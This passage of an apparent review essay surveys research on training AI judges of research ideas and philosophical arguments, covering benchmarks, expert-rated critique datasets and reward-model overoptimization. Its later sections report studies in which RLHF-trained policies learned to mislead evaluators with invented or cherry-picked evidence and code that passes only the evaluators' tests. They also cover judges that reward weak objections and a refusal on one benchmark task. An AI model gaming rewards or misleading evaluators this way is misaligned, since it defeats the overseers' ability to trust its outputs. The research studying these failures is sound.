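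On a task about training a small model to do maths, the average accuracy achieved by the ideas rose from 25% to 34% over 40 rounds, but the best idea in each round got no better. On a second task, about training a language model from scratch, the policy settled on two simple changes, replacing one standard component with another and averaging saved copies of the model. These made up 51 of 128 ideas at the start and 119 of 128 near the end. The policy also wrote much less reasoning before each idea.

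The reward here was the real result, so no rater was fooled. The problem came from maximising the average reward. Suppose an ambitious idea fails nine times out of ten and otherwise reaches 70% accuracy, while a safe one always reaches 49%. If failures score zero, the ambitious idea averages 7%, so training favours the safe one, even though a researcher who can run ten experiments and keep the best might well prefer the ambitious one. In the experiment, ideas that followed longer reasoning more often failed to run, which probably led training to disfavour them for the same reason. Si and colleagues tried rewarding length and penalising similarity between ideas, but saw no clear early gains and stopped.

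Searching for good ideas worked better than training. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet could see earlier results and build on the successful ones, it raised accuracy on the maths task from 48.0% to 69.4%, just above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course. Much of the gain came from carefully tuning settings.

Predicting results is cheaper than running experiments, but *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) reports that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were no better than chance at predicting which of two ideas would do better on benchmarks, even when they could look up papers. Its solution is to train models on past results, and *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies the same approach to small models, using pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. Labels based on benchmark results avoid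 the publicity problem, but they cover only ideas that aim to raise a benchmark score.

Researchers' choice of what to do next is a poorer substitute for a result. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) describes a project's findings and asks a model which direction the authors took. One question appears to describe the experiment by Si and colleagues. The expected answer is to improve the system that runs the ideas, but Claude Opus 4.5 preferred to fix the training method, because the loss of variety was the main failure. Si and colleagues recommend both in their paper. The expected answer records a decision but doesn't show that it was the better one.

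### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose experiments and scores the models only on their results. The model being tested describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, the same one for every model, runs it and reports back. The model then decides what to try next, until it has used 40 hours on one GPU. The eight tasks include choosing training data and modelling human preferences.

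At least two of 24 recruited experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best attempt became the baseline. The main measure is

compute multiplier = processor time the expert needed / processor time the model needed

to reach the same score. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost per attempt. It refused one of the eight tasks, so the figure rests on seven.

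This is the strongest evidence in this area that a model can have good research judgement, since neither fluent writing nor a sympathetic reader could raise the score. But it measures a fairly narrow kind of judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model compare 540 of the models' submissions with the published literature, and it found none with a new component. Most of the stronger submissions combined known methods. The human experts' submissions contained nothing new either, so the tasks may not have required invention.

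The models also had weaknesses that the scores don't show. The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance. The retailer made a similar mistake when it relied on a figure without asking what could have produced it.

Clear feedback seems to matter a lot. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts had worked with the scores visible, which puts the model at a disadvantage in the comparison. But most research offers no such scores. *TasteVal* also starts after someone has chosen the problem, and that choice may require more insight than anything that follows.

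### One researcher's taste

Experimental results can't settle which problems a researcher should care about. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate reward model on each researcher's ratings instead of looking for a shared standard. Two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 AI-written ideas, five for each of 400 real research requests, on a scale from −2 to 2. Three language models rated the same ideas using written criteria.

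On new requests, the reward model trained on the first researcher's ratings ordered 76.6% of that researcher's pairs correctly, and the one trained on the second researcher's ratings ordered 74.7% correctly. On the second researcher's pairs, the model trained on that researcher's own ratings scored 80.0% and the other scored 74.6%. So the two researchers had similar taste, and most of what the reward models learned wasn't specific to either one. Reward models trained on the language models' ratings did much worse, with 54–67% for the first researcher and 46–62% for the second. Those models also received a literature review as input, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a language model's ratings are a poor substitute for a particular expert's.

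Gu and colleagues then trained a small policy for each rater, with a safeguard against style. Before the reward model scores an idea, another model rewrites it in neutral language, removing promotional wording and unsupported certainty but keeping the scientific content. Training still adjusts the policy's original text, so the policy gains nothing from a sales pitch that the rewriting removes. The full reward is

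reward = taste score of the rewritten idea − penalties

The penalties cover format, length and five kinds of weakness identified by a separate judge. One of these weaknesses is presenting expected results as established facts, and penalizing it would be a useful check on Scientific Thinker's abstracts.

In one published example, the policy proposed building "dynamic, multi-agent tool-use environments" before training. After training, it proposed comparing agents in environments with explicit and implicit rules to see which were more robust. The second idea is better because it is more specific and could turn out to be wrong, and this improvement would still be visible if both ideas were worded neutrally.

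The evidence for the rewriting step is weak. One of the language-model raters preferred the full system to a version without rewriting in 45 of 76 comparisons, and chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in seven. Removing the separate judge did far more damage, with the full system winning 69 of 76 comparisons against the version without it. Gu and colleagues also haven't established how well the rewriting preserves content. If it drops the detail that makes an idea work, the reward model's score can't reflect that detail.

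One of the two researchers preferred their own policy's ideas to GPT-4.1's in 19 of 30 comparisons, and the other did in 17 of 30. The combined 36 out of 60 could easily be due to chance, and GPT-4.1 is an old model. Nobody carried out the ideas, so a researcher who likes them may still be disappointed by the results, as the reviewers of the 43 projects were.

### Ideas without a usable outcome

Outcome labels exist only for ideas that somebody tried. Citation data leave out every project that researchers abandoned or never began, and a policy that proposes unusual ideas will often produce ones unlike anything in the data. Running the experiment would supply the missing label, but this is practical only where experiments require few resources.

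Advice has a related problem, because people usually follow one recommendation and never see what the alternative would have done. If the retailer runs the app campaign and sales rise, the cause could be the campaign or a good year. Answer B's randomised comparison would supply the missing evidence, but someone has to see the need for it first. Labelling advice by whether sales rose would reward the error described in answer B.

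Other outcomes arrive too late to train the policy that produced the idea. If mathematicians need seven years of citations to judge a paper, a label for a 2026 idea becomes reliable around 2033, when that policy will be long out of use. Developers can train a judge on older ideas and hope that what it learns applies to newer ones, but the drop in accuracy between computer science and physics suggests that much of what a judge learns is specific to its data.

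Many questions have no later outcome that could serve as a label. No experiment will show whether an argument about personal identity is sound, or whether a critic has understood a novel. Citations are an unreliable substitute in philosophy, because a bad argument can attract hundreds of replies. For such questions, the labels still have to come from people who can follow the reasoning.

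## Can expert ratings teach a model to recognise a good argument?

In philosophy, even people who can follow the reasoning disagree about which conclusion it supports, so developers can't label an argument by whether it reached the right answer. If they instead reward arguments that people find convincing, a model might learn to convince people without getting better at philosophy. Its incompetence would also become harder to detect, because its bad arguments would sound as good as its good ones.

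Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography, has warned for years that AI may lag behind in philosophy, and that its ability to produce plausible output could even slow the field. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), Dai compared philosophy with drawing hands, which image generators did badly at the time. That problem was likely to be temporary, because anyone can spot a hand with six fingers and developers can photograph more hands. Good philosophy, however, is scarce and slow to produce, and it is hard to tell whether a model is getting better at it.

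A sceptical commenter replied that this is one case of a general problem, since training on human approval rewards whatever looks good in any field, including economic policy. The commenter also expected people to notice if an AI was bad at philosophy and to avoid giving it power. The first point weakens the second, because if training on approval produces work that only looks good, people may well miss the AI's incompetence.

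In a similar forum exchange, one participant asked how else anyone would train such a model. Imitating human philosophers and checking answers for consistency both seem to depend on what somebody finds plausible. This is fair, but some judgements of plausibility are much better than others. A philosopher's verdict after an hour of discussion would make very different training data from a crowdworker's first impression.

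Training on expert ratings only works if experts can recognise better philosophy than they can write. The pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, thinks they usually can, since it is easier to see that the philosopher Derek Parfit's work is very good than to match it. Bentham's Bulldog proposes that philosophers grade AI systems on competence, regardless of whether they agree with the conclusions, and that the resulting systems grade the next generation. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might be equally competent, so this process could improve the arguments on both sides without settling the disagreement.

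Leike (2022), *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, is an essay about using AI to help make AI safe. In an exchange beneath it, one participant doubted that evaluating philosophy is always easier than producing it, and imagined an AI writing a charismatic manifesto that persuades its readers and is very hard to refute. Carlsmith writes in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that philosophy may be harder to evaluate than other fields where experiments are difficult. Forecasters can practise on short-range questions that are soon answered, but people working on ethics never get that kind of feedback.

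Carlsmith also doubts that ethics has a single correct method, and wants AI to do the kind of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection. If that is the goal, careful human judgement partly defines what the model should learn, as well as serving as a substitute for the truth. But experts' ratings today may differ from what they would endorse after long reflection.

### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

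In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call a question conceptual if nobody has access to the answer or an agreed method for finding it, but people can still make progress by arguing. Since answers to these questions can't be checked, they rate arguments instead. They think people can agree more easily about how good an argument is than about its conclusion, especially when the argument responds to a particular text.

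Their example is utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most good overall. Suppose Alice defends it, and Bob objects that it fails when the amount of good is infinite. His objection is sensible if Alice is defending utilitarianism in general, but nearly irrelevant if she has said she is only discussing finite cases. People can agree about that whatever they think of utilitarianism.

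The dataset, later named LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), contains short and long texts that defend a position, critiques of those texts, and experts' ratings of the critiques. The 2025 version had 951 critiques of 442 positions in ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind, politics, AI safety and other fields. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Rating a critique of a short text took 5 to 15 minutes on average. The raters scored each one from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

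- **Centrality:** how badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- **Strength:** how far the critique refutes those claims.
- **Correctness:** how much of what the critique says is true.
- **Clarity:** how precisely a careful reader can tell what it is arguing.
- **Dead weight:** how much of the text contributes nothing to the argument.
- **Single issue:** whether it keeps to one objection.
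- **Overall:** how good it is, all things considered.

Strength multiplied by centrality estimates how much of the position the critique refutes. Suppose a text argues that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either one would establish Z. Z then has a 75% chance of being true. Refuting X lowers this to 50%, a drop of a third, so an attack on X has a centrality of about 0.33. If the attack only halves the chance of X, its strength is 0.5 and the product is about 0.17.

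This product is close to a measure of depth because it depends on whether the critique reaches the considerations that decide the question. If the position is the retailer's reasoning about the phone app, the objection that keen customers are more likely to install the app would score highly because it attacks the only support for the campaign. The reminder that a campaign costs money would score poorly because anyone proposing a campaign already knows that, and the rubric gives little or no strength to such points, which it calls "priced in".

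Under the rubric, raters must also judge a critique's strength without regard to how confidently it states its conclusion, and give no credit for appeals to authority. They must judge an objection by how it would affect someone who hadn't thought of it, so a point doesn't score lower because an expert already knows it. This partly solves the problem that insight depends on the reader, because every rater has roughly the same reader in mind.

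Insight makes only a small difference to the overall score. Raters start by multiplying strength by centrality, then adjust the result. Insight and good writing might raise a middling critique from 0.5 to 0.6. A perfect refutation surrounded by muddled and mistaken text might get 0.5.

A policy rewarded mainly for the product of strength and centrality could exploit the rubric by listing every objection it can generate, in case one succeeds. Adding failed objections to a successful one generally leaves that product unchanged, although it lowers correctness and can lower the overall score. The rubric also doesn't count long-winded explanation as dead weight.

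### Right verdict, wrong reason

Many philosophers hold that no claim about what someone ought to do follows from claims about what is the case. One text in LMCA tries to refute this with two premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. Both premises look descriptive, since one is about what Aunt Dahlia believes and the other is about whether her beliefs are true.

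One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is mistaken, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and someone who thinks she is wrong about Bertie can still accept the premise. Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Another critique opens with the same sentence but finds the "ought" in the second premise, that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. This premise implies that whenever she believes someone ought to do something, they ought to do it, which is a moral claim. The experts gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

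Claude Opus 4 scored the mistaken critique 0.9. Its written reasoning correctly identified the first premise as a description of a belief, but then treated the premise as a moral claim because the belief had moral content. It also described the critique as insightful.

The mistaken critique is hard to catch because it uses the right vocabulary and correctly concludes that the argument doesn't get from "is" to "ought". Only its reason for that conclusion is wrong. If the labels had recorded only whether the conclusion was correct, both critiques would have received the same label.

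### How close do models come to the experts?

To compare models with experts, Cooper and colleagues look at every pair of critiques of the same position. A model makes an error when it ranks a pair in the opposite order to the expert, and the error counts for more when the expert saw a bigger difference:

weighted pairwise ranking error = sum of the expert's score gaps on wrongly ranked pairs / number of pairs

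Suppose the expert gives three critiques 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model swaps the first two. It has ranked one of the three pairs wrongly, and the expert's ratings for that pair differ by 0.6, so the model's error is 0.6/3 = 0.2. Swapping the last two instead would give 0.2/3, or about 0.07. If the model ties two critiques, only half the difference between their expert ratings is counted. The final figure is the average error over all positions.

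In September 2025, GPT-5 had the lowest error, at 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. Random ratings get about half of the total gap wrong, so GPT-5 got about 23% of it wrong. More capable models generally had lower error.

To measure agreement between experts, Cooper and colleagues use a second loss, which also takes the other dimensions into account. Each term below is the absolute difference between two sets of ratings:

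loss = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (strength × centrality) + 0.1 × correctness + 0.1 × clarity + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

(Very unclear critiques get a simpler formula.) For the mistaken critique about Aunt Dahlia, Claude Opus 4's ratings differed from those of Emery Cooper, the main rater, by 0.9 overall, 0.9 on strength times centrality and 1 on correctness. Its loss was therefore 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.1 = 0.73. The table compares three other experts' average losses with GPT-5's on the same critiques, using Cooper's first ratings as the standard.

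| Expert | Critiques | Expert's loss | GPT-5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

The experts' ratings were closer to Cooper's than GPT-5's were, though not by a huge margin. The experts all worked on the project, so their agreement shows that people who know the rubric well can apply it consistently. Philosophers from other traditions might agree less, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that different raters could have produced different results.

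Discussion reduced most large disagreements between raters to 0.3 or less. Four people first rated 52 critiques independently, and two others rated some of them. The raters then spent seven to eight hours in meetings, with instructions to change a rating only in response to an argument, never just because others disagreed. The disagreements usually came from different readings of the text and different views of how much detail a refutation needs. The raters largely agreed on the strength of one critique despite holding opposite views about its conclusion, as the project's central idea predicts.

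Three disagreements stayed large. One concerned a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic mix, by relocating households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. Raters gave it overall scores from 0.13 to 0.70 because they disagreed about how far someone making the proposal would already have taken that right into account. So raters can imagine the same reader and still score a critique differently, because they disagree about what that reader knows.

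The human raters' independent first ratings were also fairly close to the average after discussion, with losses of 0.081 to 0.127, compared with 0.169 for GPT-5. This comparison slightly favours the humans because their own final ratings are part of the average. Still, the raters agreed much more than conference reviewers do about which papers are best.

Extra reasoning barely helped the models in 2025. With extra reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1's ranking error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. The prompt asked every model to think step by step, so the models did some reasoning even without the extra. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train extended reasoning mainly on maths and code, and that the skill doesn't carry over to conceptual questions.

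If they are right, the 2025 results are weak evidence against a plan that Bentham's Bulldog attributes to the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would find out which ways of reasoning work best on checkable questions, then trust AI systems that reason in those ways to do philosophy. The evidence is weak because the plan is meant for far more capable systems.

### Scores in 2026

By August 2026 the LMCA dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines it with two other tests. LMCA makes up 60% of the index. Another 20% tests whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are consistent, for example whether it ever considers "A and B" more likely than A alone. The last 20% comes from multiple-choice questions about decision theory, such as how to act when someone can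 accurately predict what you will do.

Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 73.6 out of 100 and a margin of error of 2.1. Scores had been rising roughly linearly since late 2024, so later models have probably done better. According to the research group Epoch AI, the LMCA part is now the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, even an ideal judge would score only about 85 on this part. If it also had perfect scores on the other two tests, its score on the whole index would be 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100 = 91.

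The index is a rough guide to how well models judge arguments. A model can hold perfectly consistent beliefs that are all wrong, and Claude Fable 5 already answers 98% of the decision theory questions correctly. The new LMCA score also pools critiques of different positions, so a model can raise its correlation by knowing which kinds of critique tend to be weak, even if it can't tell which of two critiques of the same text is better.

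Cooper and colleagues want to improve conceptual reasoning because much of the work on AI risk depends on it. williawa (2026) argues in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* that this is a mistake. In williawa's view, weak conceptual reasoning is a large part of what stops today's somewhat misaligned models from scheming, and strengthening it could make them dangerous sooner.

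### Training a judge on the ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) describes an attempt to turn the LMCA ratings into something like a reward model. The researchers started with Qwen 3.6-27B, an open-weight model, and prompted it to rate each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9. They used the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each, as the score instead of sampling one digit. This judge takes much less compute to run than one that writes out its reasoning, and it gives the same score every time.

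An initial test measured how much accuracy models lose when they give a single digit without written reasoning. The untrained Qwen model had a ranking error of 0.108 with a single digit and 0.100 with written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 gained more from reasoning, with its error falling from 0.065 to 0.050. This is some evidence that reasoning helps newer models judge arguments, although the test was small and only compared reasoning with no reasoning.

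The training target spreads probability around the expert's rating in a bell curve:

target(k) ∝ exp(−(k − m)² / 2σ²)

loss = −Σ target(k) × log p(k)

Here k is a digit, m is the expert's rating on the ten-digit scale, σ sets the width of the curve, and p(k) is the probability the model gives to k. For example, if m is 7 and σ is 1, the target gives about 40% to 7, 24% each to 6 and 8, and 5% each to 5 and 9. Training therefore penalises an answer of 6 much less than an answer of 1, which makes sense because the expert's rating is itself uncertain. If training used the average alone, a model could get it right for a middling critique by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9.

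The researchers split the critiques into training and test sets in five ways and trained a judge on each training set for three epochs, or passes through the data. Error on the test critiques fell in all five cases. The trained judges closed about half of the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8, and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Three epochs were too few. The researchers trained another judge for twelve epochs on one of the splits, using only 262 critiques because they set some aside to monitor training. The table shows the ranking error on that split for both the original English critiques and Mandarin translations.

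| Training | English critiques | Mandarin translations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1106 | 0.0980 |
| Three epochs | 0.0758 | 0.0835 |
| Twelve epochs | 0.0532 | 0.0547 |

After twelve epochs, the judge's error on unseen English critiques had roughly halved, so it had learned something that applied beyond its training examples. It also reproduced its training ratings almost perfectly, which usually suggests some memorisation. Only 262 expert-rated critiques were needed for this improvement, presumably because a model of this size already had most of the required ability and training mainly taught it which standard to apply. The result comes from a single split of the data, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

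### Did it learn to judge arguments or to spot their authors?

Cooper and colleagues warned in 2025 that a model could probably do well on their dataset "in meaningless ways". The model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, and the long ones the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong, so a judge could rank many pairs correctly by recognising who wrote each critique. Similarly, a detector of AI prose could predict expert readers' choices in fiction. The human raters couldn't see the source either, but they could often tell when a language model had written a critique.

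The trained judge improved mostly on weak critiques, and language models wrote most of those. One test split contained 58 model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. The original Qwen model gave them an average of 0.72 and scored 29% of them at 0.9 or above. It also overrated the 42 equally poor human-written critiques, but scored only 10% of them that highly. After training, it scored no critique in either group at 0.9 or above.

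The fall from 29% to 0% overstates the improvement in judgement. Critiques in LMCA average a little over 0.3, so a judge could stop giving high scores to bad critiques just by learning to score everything lower. The ranking error is better evidence because a uniform drop wouldn't change it. The original 29% is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers deliberately added model-written critiques that LLM judges had rated highly or disagreed about.

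To test whether the judge relied on style, the researchers had it rate reworded versions of the critiques. The judge still outperformed the original model, so it can't just have memorised particular phrases. But the original model's ratings also barely changed after rewording, even though many of them were badly wrong, so a judge can give stable ratings for bad reasons. Rewording doesn't make a vague objection specific or reduce the number of small points in a critique, so the judge could have learned to recognise typical AI content without following the argument.

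The Mandarin test changes the wording far more. After three epochs of training, two of the five judges did worse than the original model on the translations. The judge trained for twelve epochs did almost as well in Mandarin as in English, so it probably does not rely on English style. However, translation still preserves a critique's length, structure and choice of points.

A more direct test would be to rank only the model-written critiques of each position, or only the human-written ones, so that telling human from model writing wouldn't help. The pair about Aunt Dahlia is a good template for such tests, because the critiques share an opening sentence and a verdict but give different reasons.

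Cooper rated nearly all the critiques, and many have no other rating. A judge trained on these ratings may learn Cooper's own views along with the general standard, particularly where a critique appeals to intuition. The experts agree closely, which suggests that Cooper's own views are a small part of what the judge learns. Comparing its ratings of the test critiques with the other experts' ratings would show how large that part is.

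### Judges that accept too much

Like *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) provides evidence that language models are too generous to weak objections. It tests them on an old exercise in philosophy, in which one person proposes a definition, another describes a case that the definition gets wrong, and the first person repairs it. For instance, one definition was that a game is an activity done for fun. Poker played by a stressed professional who isn't enjoying it is a counterexample, since poker is still a game.

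Claude Opus 4.5 played both sides for 20 concepts, including friend, weed and lying. Five people (the two authors and three graduate students in philosophy) then judged 60 of its counterexamples. On average they accepted 32% as valid, while Opus 4.5, acting as judge, accepted 60%. A person and Opus disagreed about a counterexample in 108 cases, and in 96 of them Opus was the one that accepted it.

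In these figures, a given human rater agreed with Opus 90% of the time when it rejected a counterexample, but only 47% of the time when it accepted one. Agreement on acceptances matters more for training a policy, because the policy learns to produce whatever the judge accepts.

Opus was still detecting a real difference in quality. Its kappa with the majority verdict of the human raters was 0.42, compared with 0.10 to 0.38 between pairs of human raters. Part of this advantage arises because a majority verdict is less noisy than one person's. But Opus's kappas with individual raters, 0.23 to 0.46, were also at least as high as those between people. Its main fault was that it accepted counterexamples too readily.

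People agreed much less here than in LMCA, though the two studies measure agreement differently. This is probably because judging a counterexample often means deciding whether a concept applies to a borderline case, which is close to judging a conclusion. One counterexample was children's make-believe without fixed rules. Four of the five people said this isn't a game, while Opus said it is and cited developmental psychologists. The appeal to authority would get no credit under LMCA's rubric, but Opus's verdict is defensible, since many people would call make-believe a game.

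Drucker and Mahowald also let three older models take turns for 50 rounds, with Opus 4.5 judging the results. The definitions grew from 11 words to 95 on average, but their rated accuracy stopped improving after about two rounds. The share of valid counterexamples fell from 48% to 9%, and both figures are probably too high because the judge was so lenient. So many of the repairs must have answered invalid objections, and the definitions filled up with special cases. The experiment involved no training, but it shows what can happen when a model keeps revising its work to satisfy weak criticism.

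Expert ratings may be able to correct this leniency, as they did when the trained Qwen judge stopped giving top scores to poor critiques. It isn't clear whether the correction would last if the judge's scores were used as a reward. When the researchers wrote up their results, they hadn't trained a policy against the judge, and they expected reward hacking to be a major challenge. The judge's training data included some critiques that fooled earlier judges, but a policy in training would keep finding new ones that fool this judge.

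LMCA would make that experiment convenient to run. A policy could write new critiques of the existing positions, and experts could rate them under the original rubric. Cooper and colleagues report that a model can grade a new critique fairly accurately if it is given the rubric and the rated critiques of the same text, but a policy might fool that grader just as it might fool the judge. Some of the experts should therefore be people whose ratings weren't used in training. If the judge's scores rose but these experts' ratings didn't, the policy would have learned to write the kind of argument that Dai warned about.

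## Do reasoning judges and rubrics hold up as training rewards?

A judge can do well on a fixed test set and still fail as a training reward, because training pushes the policy toward answers that the judge overrates, and the test set may contain few of them.

### Picking the best of n

Best-of-n selection shows the problem in its simplest form. A policy writes n answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score:

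score = quality + judge's error

Two imaginary judges score answers whose quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The noisy judge makes random errors, also with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The gullible judge measures quality perfectly, except that one answer in a hundred contains a trick, such as an invented finding, that adds 6 points to its score without changing its quality. On random pairs, the noisy judge picks the better answer 75% of the time and the gullible judge 99% of the time. The table splits the selected answer's average score into quality and the judge's error.

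| Answers per prompt | Noisy judge: quality | Noisy judge: error | Gullible judge: quality | Gullible judge: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.51 | 0.89 |
| 64 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 1.32 | 2.85 |
| 256 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.83 | 5.54 |

As the number of answers grows, error stays at half the noisy judge's score. The developer overestimates the selected answer by more and more, but its quality keeps rising. With the gullible judge, error grows from 19% of the score to 87%, and quality falls once the judge starts selecting answers that use tricks. At 256 answers, the gullible judge selects much worse answers than the noisy one, even though its accuracy is 99% and the noisy judge's is 75%.

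Reinforcement learning can exploit such a judge faster than best-of-n, because training makes the trick more common each time it receives a high reward. With best-of-n, the trick appears only when the policy produces it by chance.

### Early measurements

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

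They found a simple formula for each method:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, and α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 1.4 for 16 answers and 2.4 for 1,000. The gold score peaks at α²/4β when d = α/2β, so halving β doubles the peak score. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

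Gao and colleagues also show that independent, normally distributed errors, like the noisy judge's, could never make the gold score fall. Since it did fall, the proxies must have had some other kind of error. Larger proxies and more data helped. Penalizing the policy for moving away from the original worked like stopping training early and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the original policy, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

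The gold model was trained on human labels, so the experiment doesn't measure the harm from mistaken preferences that raters share. Lambert's test with a split dataset has the same limitation.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods such as DPO, which don't use a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard, and correcting for length didn't remove the problem. The effect of dataset size is less clear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect. Such a law would help developers decide how many expert labels to buy.

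### More approval, no more correct answers

People can be fooled too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small policies, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. The first had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. Its reward came from either a model trained on Chatbot Arena votes or one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. There were too few human ratings of programs, so the second policy earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests for each problem, much as people checked programs in a pilot study.

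Thirty-five freelancers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether the output came from the model before or after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate before (%) | Error rate after (%) | Rise in wrong outputs accepted (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
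| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8 | 48.2 | 23.5 |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9 | 58.5 | 24.1 |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3 | 45.7 | 18.3 |

After training, the outputs were correct only slightly more often. In one of the question-answering runs, evaluators did worse than chance. The policy had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to defend wrong answers consistently. The programming policy wrote code that was harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests but failed others.

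The time limits probably made this worse. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too long to read carefully in three minutes, and an expert with an hour might have caught many of the errors. The programming reward also favoured code that handled only easy cases. Still, much paid rating work happens under time pressure, and neither policy had instructions to mislead anyone.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

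A judge that writes out its reasoning might be harder to fool, if the reasoning affects its verdict. Developers typically train generative reward models by rewarding each evaluation whose verdict matches the label, as Tong and colleagues did with Scientific Judge. This doesn't check the reasoning. A bad argument in maths rarely produces the right number, but a judge choosing between two answers can be right half the time by guessing, so a correct verdict is weaker evidence of good reasoning.

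*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compares judges' critiques with those of human annotators. It reports that 20–30% of correct verdicts came with a flawed critique, and that the figure was about 44% for one small reward model. In one example, a judge chose the better of two answers about the French Revolution because of its structure, and said that both were accurate. The human annotator had chosen the same answer because the other contained historical errors.

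The percentages may be too high, because a sound reason that the annotator didn't mention could count as a flaw. But language models had trouble recognising sound critiques without a human critique for comparison. On 49 hand-labelled examples, GPT-5-mini was right 49% of the time when it judged a critique directly, and 86% of the time when it compared the critique's main points with those of a human critique.

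In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned this comparison into a measure called rationale consistency. They took HelpSteer3 pairs for which experts had explained their preferences, and used a language model to split each explanation into separate reasons. The judge being tested lists five reasons of its own, and another model matches the two lists, using each reason at most once. The score is the share of the experts' reasons that the judge also gave.

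One test pair consisted of two sets of advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the right set. o3 gave three of the four human reasons, including that the losing advertisements were too long and never named the product. o3-mini gave none of them. It cited as strengths the winner's emoji and its heading's claim to respect the limit. Across the whole test, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4 on that measure.

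Training on verdicts alone made the judge's reasons worse. Rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21 on the HelpSteer3 pairs and from 0.24 to 0.17 on creative writing. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. The judge had apparently learned that it could earn the reward more easily without checking the evidence.

The researchers then multiplied the verdict reward by a reward for the reasons:

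reward = (verdict correct: 1 or 0) × average precision of the reasons

Average precision is higher when a judge lists the matching reasons first. If the human gave four reasons and the judge's first and third match, the score is (1/1 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.42. If only the judge's fourth and fifth match, it is (1/4 + 2/5)/4, or about 0.16. With this reward, consistency rose to 0.37 on HelpSteer3 but only to 0.25 on creative writing. The larger judge's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 87.1% on RM-Bench and from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench, a test of difficult knowledge and reasoning questions.

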